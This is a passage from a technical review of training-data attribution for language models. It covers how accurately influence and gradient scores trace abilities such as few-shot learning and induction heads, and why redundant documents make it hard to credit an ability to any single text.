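Training 500 copies of a large model takes too much compute, so Li and colleagues used a version of the tail-patch test for larger models. In their GPT-2 experiments, the gradient methods with the highest LDS also did best on this test. For Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, one training step on LoRIF's top 48 texts raised the probability of the model's answers by 0.39 per cent, compared with 0.18 per cent for an earlier method. A language model also rated the relevance of the top result for each query. Its ratings averaged 2.9 out of 5, and it judged 16 per cent of the results completely irrelevant.

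This search covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, each cut to at most 512 tokens, and none of the pretraining data. Preparing the gradients took about 195 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At that rate, a corpus the size of C4 would take nearly two years. A large company could divide the work among thousands of processors, so computing time alone doesn't rule out a full search. But nobody has shown that the scores remain accurate for pretraining data at this scale.

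Liu and colleagues ran speed tests on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but checked their scores against retraining only on models with up to 7 billion. Each of those smaller models was trained for just 16 steps, on 512 short sequences in batches of 32.

### Errors that build up during training

Training length matters most for methods that try to follow a text's effect from the step that used it to the end of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods' estimates with an exact replay of training that skipped one text at one step and kept everything else the same. This comparison avoids nearly all the noise between random seeds.

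The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Existing methods treat every update as a plain gradient step, although developers train most language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared it with the plain-gradient version. The table gives both versions' rank correlations with the exact replay.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient steps | Accounting for AdamW |
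|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Even with the right optimiser, the estimates got worse as the learning rate rose. They also got worse with more training steps after the text, because the method treats each update as linear, which adds a small error every time. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the method ranked training images almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, whatever the learning rate.

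Deng and colleagues then used the scores to choose training examples for the same classifiers, predicting each example's effect a set number of steps ahead. The best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. Predicting further ahead added more error than information.

Scores are most reliable over short stretches of training, so they are better suited to estimating what a text would do to the model now than to tracing an ability back to its origin. Induction heads, for example, form near the beginning of pretraining, which usually combines a high learning rate with more than 100,000 steps.

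Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead differentiate through the whole of training without simplifying it, and report near-exact predictions of how a model's outputs change with its training data. In Liu and colleagues' 16-step test on GPT-2, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.833 with the results of retraining, while the AdamW method reached 0.845 in less time.

According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating the derivative for one query takes about as much computation as the training run itself. Tracing thousands of separate facts this way would take too much computation. Few-shot ability is more practical to trace because researchers can add up the losses on hundreds of prompts and treat the total as one query. The six tasks in the OPT study would need six such calculations. At OPT's size, that is still far more computation than most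 research groups can manage, but it is feasible for a small model whose training they control.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

If training data affected small and large models in the same way, researchers could run compute-intensive tests on small models and apply the results to large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether this holds by training language models of 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, and the other four came from automatic selection methods. For each test set, they compared the losses of small and large models across the ten datasets.

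A model with 57 million weights, trained with 1/175 of the computation used for the largest model, usually predicted the larger model's loss very well. It explained 99 per cent of the variation in that loss on C4 text and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 97 per cent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. It explained only 65 per cent on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in an accompanying passage. The 40-million-weight model was a poorer predictor on SQuAD and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

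SQuAD and LAMBADA both resemble a few-shot prompt in that the model has to use text it has just read. Small models predicted results very well on LAMBADA but only weakly on SQuAD, so these two test sets can't show whether the use of context makes a task hard to predict from small models.

The study also compared whole datasets, which is much easier than comparing individual texts because replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers changes far more of what a model reads than removing one document does. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the attribution of individual examples only on image classifiers. Scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest ImageNet model's outputs almost as well as scores from that model itself, with an LDS of 0.19 instead of 0.21. Both figures are low, which the researchers attribute to weak methods and random variation in training.

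Evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to score 939,343 fine-tuning examples with less compute. They found that computing the gradients with a smaller model reduced quality too much, and that one model's gradients didn't always work for another model's answers. The same method separated insecure code from secure code with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random insecure example above a random secure one) of 0.87 in a Mistral model but only 0.60 in a Qwen model. A score that works on one model may therefore be little better than chance on another, even with the same data.

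For induction heads, text patterns found with a 14-million-parameter model helped a 160-million-parameter model. But Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts were of a different kind at 52 billion parameters than at 810 million, and no study of proxy models has covered that range.

### Which tests have covered few-shot ability

Of these tests, only the continued-pretraining test seems to have been applied to gradient scores for few-shot prompts, and Han and colleagues applied it to one model. Nobody appears to have published an LDS, a leave-one-out result, a full-corpus search or a comparison across model sizes for such prompts. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained models without high-scoring texts, but they measured the effect on copying and the ICL score.

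It is hard to test the scores by retraining because retraining is practical only for small models, which have little few-shot ability to trace. The GPT-2 models in the LoRIF experiments have 124 million weights, and Sabry and Belz's model of about that size learned almost nothing from the labels in its prompts.

Khaddaj and colleagues' results suggest a way around this. On HellaSwag, small models that did no better than guessing still predicted how changing the data would affect the large model, because their losses changed with the data even when their accuracy didn't. Researchers could likewise calculate an LDS from the loss on few-shot answers. To isolate the model's use of the examples in the prompt, they could subtract the loss on prompts with correct labels from the loss on the same prompts with shuffled labels, and test whether any score predicts how that difference varies with the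 training data.

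## Whether an ability can be credited to individual documents

Even perfectly accurate scores might not show which documents gave a model an ability. A score measures the effect of one particular change to the training data, and the same document can matter a lot under one change and not at all under another.

### An ability that needs 1,000 documents

Suppose a model gains an ability after training on 1,000 useful documents, and its corpus holds 5,000 of them, all equally useful. If researchers remove any one of these and retrain, 4,999 remain and the ability still appears, so exact leave-one-out retraining gives each a score of zero. But if they remove 4,001, only 999 remain and the ability never appears.

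| Change involving one useful document | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove it from the full corpus | The model still gains the ability |
| Give it slightly more weight | The model still gains the ability |
| Remove it after removing 4,000 others | The model never gains the ability |
| Remove it from the first 1,000 useful documents the model reads | The ability appears one useful document later |

All four answers are correct. If the corpus had held exactly 1,000 useful documents, removing any one would have prevented the ability. Every document would then score 1 because it had no substitute, even though the documents would be no better than before.

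Experiments on random subsets have the same problem. A random half of the corpus would contain about 2,500 useful documents, with a standard deviation of 35, so practically every model trained on a half would gain the ability. There would be no differences between those models against which an LDS could test predictions. If each model were trained on a random fifth instead, about half of the models would gain the ability, and the number of useful documents in each subset would predict which ones.

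### Dividing the credit equally

One alternative is to divide the credit instead of asking what a single removal would do. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, mention two rules for this from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value imagines adding the documents to an empty corpus in every possible order, and averages how much the result changes when document $z$ arrives:

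$$\phi(z) = \operatorname{average\ over\ orders}\big[F(\text{earlier documents and } z) - F(\text{earlier documents})\big]$$

Here $F$ is 1 if a model trained on those documents has the ability and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever order the documents are added in, $F$ changes only when the 1,000th useful document is added. Each of the 5,000 useful documents is equally likely to be the 1,000th, so each gets a share of 1/5,000, and the shares add up to 1.

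This is a reasonable way to divide a payment among the documents' owners, but it doesn't predict the effect of any change to the corpus. Removing one document wouldn't reduce the ability by 1/5,000. The shares also depend on how many substitutes there are. Adding another 5,000 useful documents would halve every share, even if the trained model behaved as before.

Credit also depends on the unit chosen. Suppose 4,500 of the useful documents come from one website and 500 from another. Adding up the documents' shares gives the smaller website 10 per cent of the credit. But if the websites are the units, the smaller one gets nothing, because its 500 documents are too few to produce the ability on their own and the other 4,500 are enough without them.

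The Banzhaf value averages over all subsets of the corpus instead of all orders. Nearly all subsets contain about half of the useful documents, far more than 1,000, so adding one more almost never makes a difference. In this example, each document's value is less than one in $10^{400}$. Both rules give the documents equal credit, but the amount each document receives is very different under the two rules.

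### Group effects in trained models

Redundancy occurs in practice, although real documents are not equally useful and real abilities may not have a sharp threshold. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed examples of an unusual construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from the training data. The models still learned the construction because related ones remained. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested influence functions on properties that plausibly depend on specific examples. They acknowledge that if a model acquires a property by combining what it learned from different texts, no set of examples fully isolates that property.

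Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether adding up the influence scores of individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data, including clusters of similar examples. The sums ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated how much the removals changed the model. The researchers also constructed cases where this pattern fails, so good ranking isn't guaranteed even for simple models.

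Influence functions add up because they treat the effect of each text as a straight line, not because retraining works that way. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, added a correction for pairs of texts. For a group $S$ and a quantity $f$, such as the loss on a query, they estimate the effect of removal as

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

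where $N$ is the number of training texts, $u_S$ is the sum of the texts' individual effects on the weights (before dividing by $N$), and $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second is larger when the texts move the weights in similar directions.

Suppose the first term is 0.01 nats and the second is 0.0001 nats for one text. For 100 identical texts, the first term grows 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold, so each equals 1 nat. The usual sum therefore predicts only half of the total effect of 2 nats. For texts added to the corpus, the second term instead reduces the total effect, because a second copy helps less than the first.

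The corrected estimates tracked the results of retraining better than ordinary sums on all six combinations of dataset and model, though the largest model was a small image classifier. Heo and colleagues also used the correction to select instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The corrected method outperformed earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks, whereas standard influence-based selection did worse than random selection.

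The correction wouldn't help in the threshold example. Near the full corpus, removing one document or a hundred changes nothing, so both terms are zero. An estimate based on small changes cannot detect a loss that begins only after 4,001 removals.

### Learning from groups instead of single texts

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned directly from the effects of groups of examples instead of estimating the effects of small changes. They fine-tuned a model with 500 million weights on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and measured the loss on other examples. They then trained their method, AirRep, to predict which subsets would help the model most on a given query.

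AirRep converts each text into a vector and compares it with the query's vector. Instead of simply adding the similarities $s_i$, it weights them:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

If a group contains one text with a similarity of 3 and one with a similarity of 0, the score is 2.86. Adding a copy of the first text raises the score only to 2.93, whereas a plain sum would rise from 3 to 6. A text's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the group, so no single score for that text applies in every group.

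Across four fine-tuning datasets, the original text encoder had an average LDS of 0.077. Sun and colleagues raised this to 0.198 by training the encoder without the weighting, and to 0.262 by training it with the weighting. The best gradient method scored 0.185. Adding the weighting to existing methods without training it helped only slightly. These results support treating texts as groups, but AirRep hasn't been shown to work as well on pretraining data, where its LDS was between 0.14 and 0.16 in Dagli and colleagues' experiments.

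*STRIDE* starts with groups too, but uses them to recover a score for each text. For each of many overlapping subsets, the method learns a small adjustment to a finished model that improves its predictions on that subset. This adjustment stands in for training on the subset. The next step is to measure how each adjustment changes the loss on a query and solve

$$y \approx Mw$$

where $y$ lists the changes in loss, $M$ records which texts are in which subsets, and $w$ contains the unknown influence of each text. This resembles pooled medical testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from many people and works out who is infected from the pattern of positive pools.

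The largest search used 1,000 subsets of about 11.4 million texts. Because this leaves far more unknowns than measurements, the calculation favours solutions in which most texts have no influence. In theory, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as $k\ln(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $k$ is the number that matter. Ignoring a constant factor, this gives 617 subsets for 50 influential texts but about 38,700 for 5,000. The method therefore suits answers that depend on a few texts better than an ability supported by thousands.

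On language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, *STRIDE* reports a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.16 to 0.18, the best of the methods compared but still a weak correlation. The method assumes that individual influences add up, and its training penalises adjustments that don't fit this assumption. Its results can't show that influence is additive or that only a few texts matter.

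### One passage in two pretraining runs

The most direct way to test whether an ability can be credited to one document is to pretrain two models whose training data differs in one example. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this 24 times with GPT-2 models of 124 million weights, trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. The two models in each pair were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one received a different text in one of the 256 rows in its batch.

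The replacement row contained a 194-token passage. The passage was ordinary prose about a real person in eight pairs, prose about an invented person in another eight, and random keyboard characters in the other eight. To measure learning, Speck and Shepard compared models trained on one of the prose passages with models trained on the other.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage predicted it better than the comparison models did, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. On average, they gave the correct token about 4 per cent more probability. The difference was in the expected direction with all eight random seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it for either passage.

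The evidence that the effect faded is stronger for the invented person than for the real one. The experiment could reliably detect a final difference of 0.025 nats for the invented person's passage, so it would probably have detected an effect that stayed at 0.039. For the real person, the detection limit was 0.079, so an unchanged effect of 0.044 could have gone unnoticed.

In the weights, by contrast, the distance between paired models at the end of training was about 44 per cent of the distance between models with different random seeds, and it was almost the same whether the passage was prose or random characters. One row had permanently moved the model's weights, but the size of the movement didn't depend on the row's content. This is a reason for caution about measures based on movement through weight space, such as the one Nishida and colleagues used.

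Speck and Shepard warn against concluding that one example has no effect. They tested one model size and one insertion point, and they didn't measure few-shot ability. But if a model's knowledge of a passage's wording fades this much, the passage's effect on a general ability would probably be even harder to detect.

### Causing an ability and changing when it appears

The best evidence for crediting particular texts comes from induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan found that some texts influenced the heads more than others, and that high-scoring texts affected how early or late the heads formed, while random texts had little effect. The continued-pretraining gains in OPT also suggest that some texts are more useful than others.

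However, both experiments tested sets of texts rather than single texts. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the heads' eventual formation as a "collective property" of the training data, because the heads ended up about as strong without the selected texts. The heads strengthened even when the researchers blocked 95 per cent of the texts.

Extending the threshold example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose the 5,000 useful documents are spread evenly through a corpus of 50,000, and the ability appears after the model has read 10,000 documents. If researchers block a tenth of the useful documents from affecting the weights, the ability appears after about 11,100. Blocking the same number of random documents would remove only about 50 useful ones and delay the ability by about 100 documents. The selected documents clearly matter, but the model gains the ability in both cases.

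If training stops after 10,500 documents, though, blocking the selected set prevents the ability from appearing. Whether the documents caused the ability or only made it appear sooner therefore depends on when researchers test the model. For a model trained far beyond the threshold, it is more accurate to say that the documents made the ability appear sooner.

A document can have far more influence than others without being indispensable. Suppose one document contributes as much as 50 ordinary ones, and 4,950 ordinary ones are also available. Its Shapley share is about 1 per cent, 50 times that of an ordinary document, but without it the model still has almost five times as many useful documents as it needs. A high score can be a good reason to repeat a document in the next training run, but it isn't evidence that the last run depended on it.

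### Whether the threshold comes from the measure

The example treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly $p^L$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers jumps from 3 to 59 per cent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

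"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models and arithmetic prompts with two solved examples. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. These results concern model size, but all-or-nothing scoring has the same effect when the amount of useful training data grows.

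Suppose the loss per token is $2e^{-n/1000}$ after a model has read $n$ useful documents.

| Useful documents | Loss per token (nats) | Accuracy on five-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 61% |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 93% |

With a smooth measure such as loss, the ability no longer appears at a particular document, and removing any one document has a small effect. But because the documents are redundant, these effects still don't add up to the effect of removing them all. Removing one of the 5,000 documents raises the loss by about 0.0000135 nats. Multiplied by 5,000, this is 0.067 nats, about 3 per cent of the 1.99 nats by which the loss rises when all of them are removed.

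Influence functions need a smooth measure of performance because they rely on derivatives, and the derivative of an all-or-nothing score is zero almost everywhere. Han and colleagues therefore searched OPT's data using the loss on few-shot answers, but tested the selected text using accuracy. A document can lower the loss on answers that were already right without changing accuracy.

Some sharp changes persist under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right choice or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous jumps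 in several continuous measures during training. The change in the ICL score when induction heads form is also a change in loss, which is a smooth measure.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training data can have a threshold effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text and varied the biographies' share of the training data. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographical facts at shares of 30 per cent or less, but about 80 per cent of them at a share of 40 per cent. The sharp change also appeared in the loss, and in a similar experiment on calculating slopes.

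More training didn't make up for a low share of biographies. When they were 20 per cent of the training data, a model with 70 million weights remembered almost none of the facts even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a small model has limited capacity, and training allocates it wherever it lowers the total loss most. Below a certain share of biographies, the loss falls more when that capacity goes to the other data.

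This makes individual credit harder to assign than in the original example, because the threshold depends on the rest of the corpus. Researchers could raise the share of biographies from 30 to 40 per cent without adding new ones, by removing about 36 per cent of the web text and repeating what remained of the mixture to keep the same training length. The removal of those web pages would then explain the new ability just as well as the biographies do. Few-shot ability may not work this way, since it probably helps a model predict many kinds of text, whereas learning a biography helps it predict only that biography.

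The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that a performance curve, whether smooth or abrupt, does not show whether an ability is emergent in the technical sense. To show that, researchers would have to identify an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

### Five kinds of claim about training data

The question "which documents gave the model this ability?" combines several claims that need different evidence. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five.

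| Question | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated measure and a stated change to the data | Whether the data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Patterns in the data, compared with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on those patterns |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that researchers didn't use to make them | Whether predicting scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
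| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also checks for side effects | Whether the original explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to use next |

The OPT search shows why the distinctions matter. Its gradient scores are evidence about contribution, its finding about token frequencies suggests an explanation, and its continued-pretraining test measures the effect of changing the data. The test succeeded on film reviews, which supports changing the data but doesn't confirm the token-frequency explanation.

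Matlin and colleagues don't treat the questions as steps to be completed in order. Developers can find that adding certain text helps before anyone knows why. And a correct account of how induction heads formed could be useless for choosing the next batch of data if the model already copies well.

### Crediting kinds of text

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should use attribution to find properties of useful data instead of ranking documents. A ranking applies to one training run, whereas researchers can look for a property in a new corpus and test whether it helps there. This also gives a much clearer answer in the threshold example, where no single useful document matters but removing all documents of that kind prevents the ability.

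The synthetic-text experiment on induction heads supports this approach. New texts with the same patterns strengthened the heads without the original documents, so the patterns explain at least part of those documents' effect.

Kinds of text can be redundant too. If 2,500 of the useful documents are computer code and 2,500 are tables, removing either kind leaves more than enough for the model to learn the ability. The kind that matters is text with the structure that code and tables share, and researchers have to define that structure without relying on the scores. Otherwise, the claim that useful text supports the ability is true by definition. Broad categories can also hide opposite effects, such as when some code helps and other code hurts.

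Sometimes the right unit for assigning credit is smaller than a document. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity much more effectively by suppressing selected tokens than by removing whole documents. In other cases, the right unit is an arrangement of documents. Shi and colleagues raised few-shot accuracy just by placing related documents in the same context window. Dividing credit among the individual documents could not explain that improvement, because only their grouping changed.
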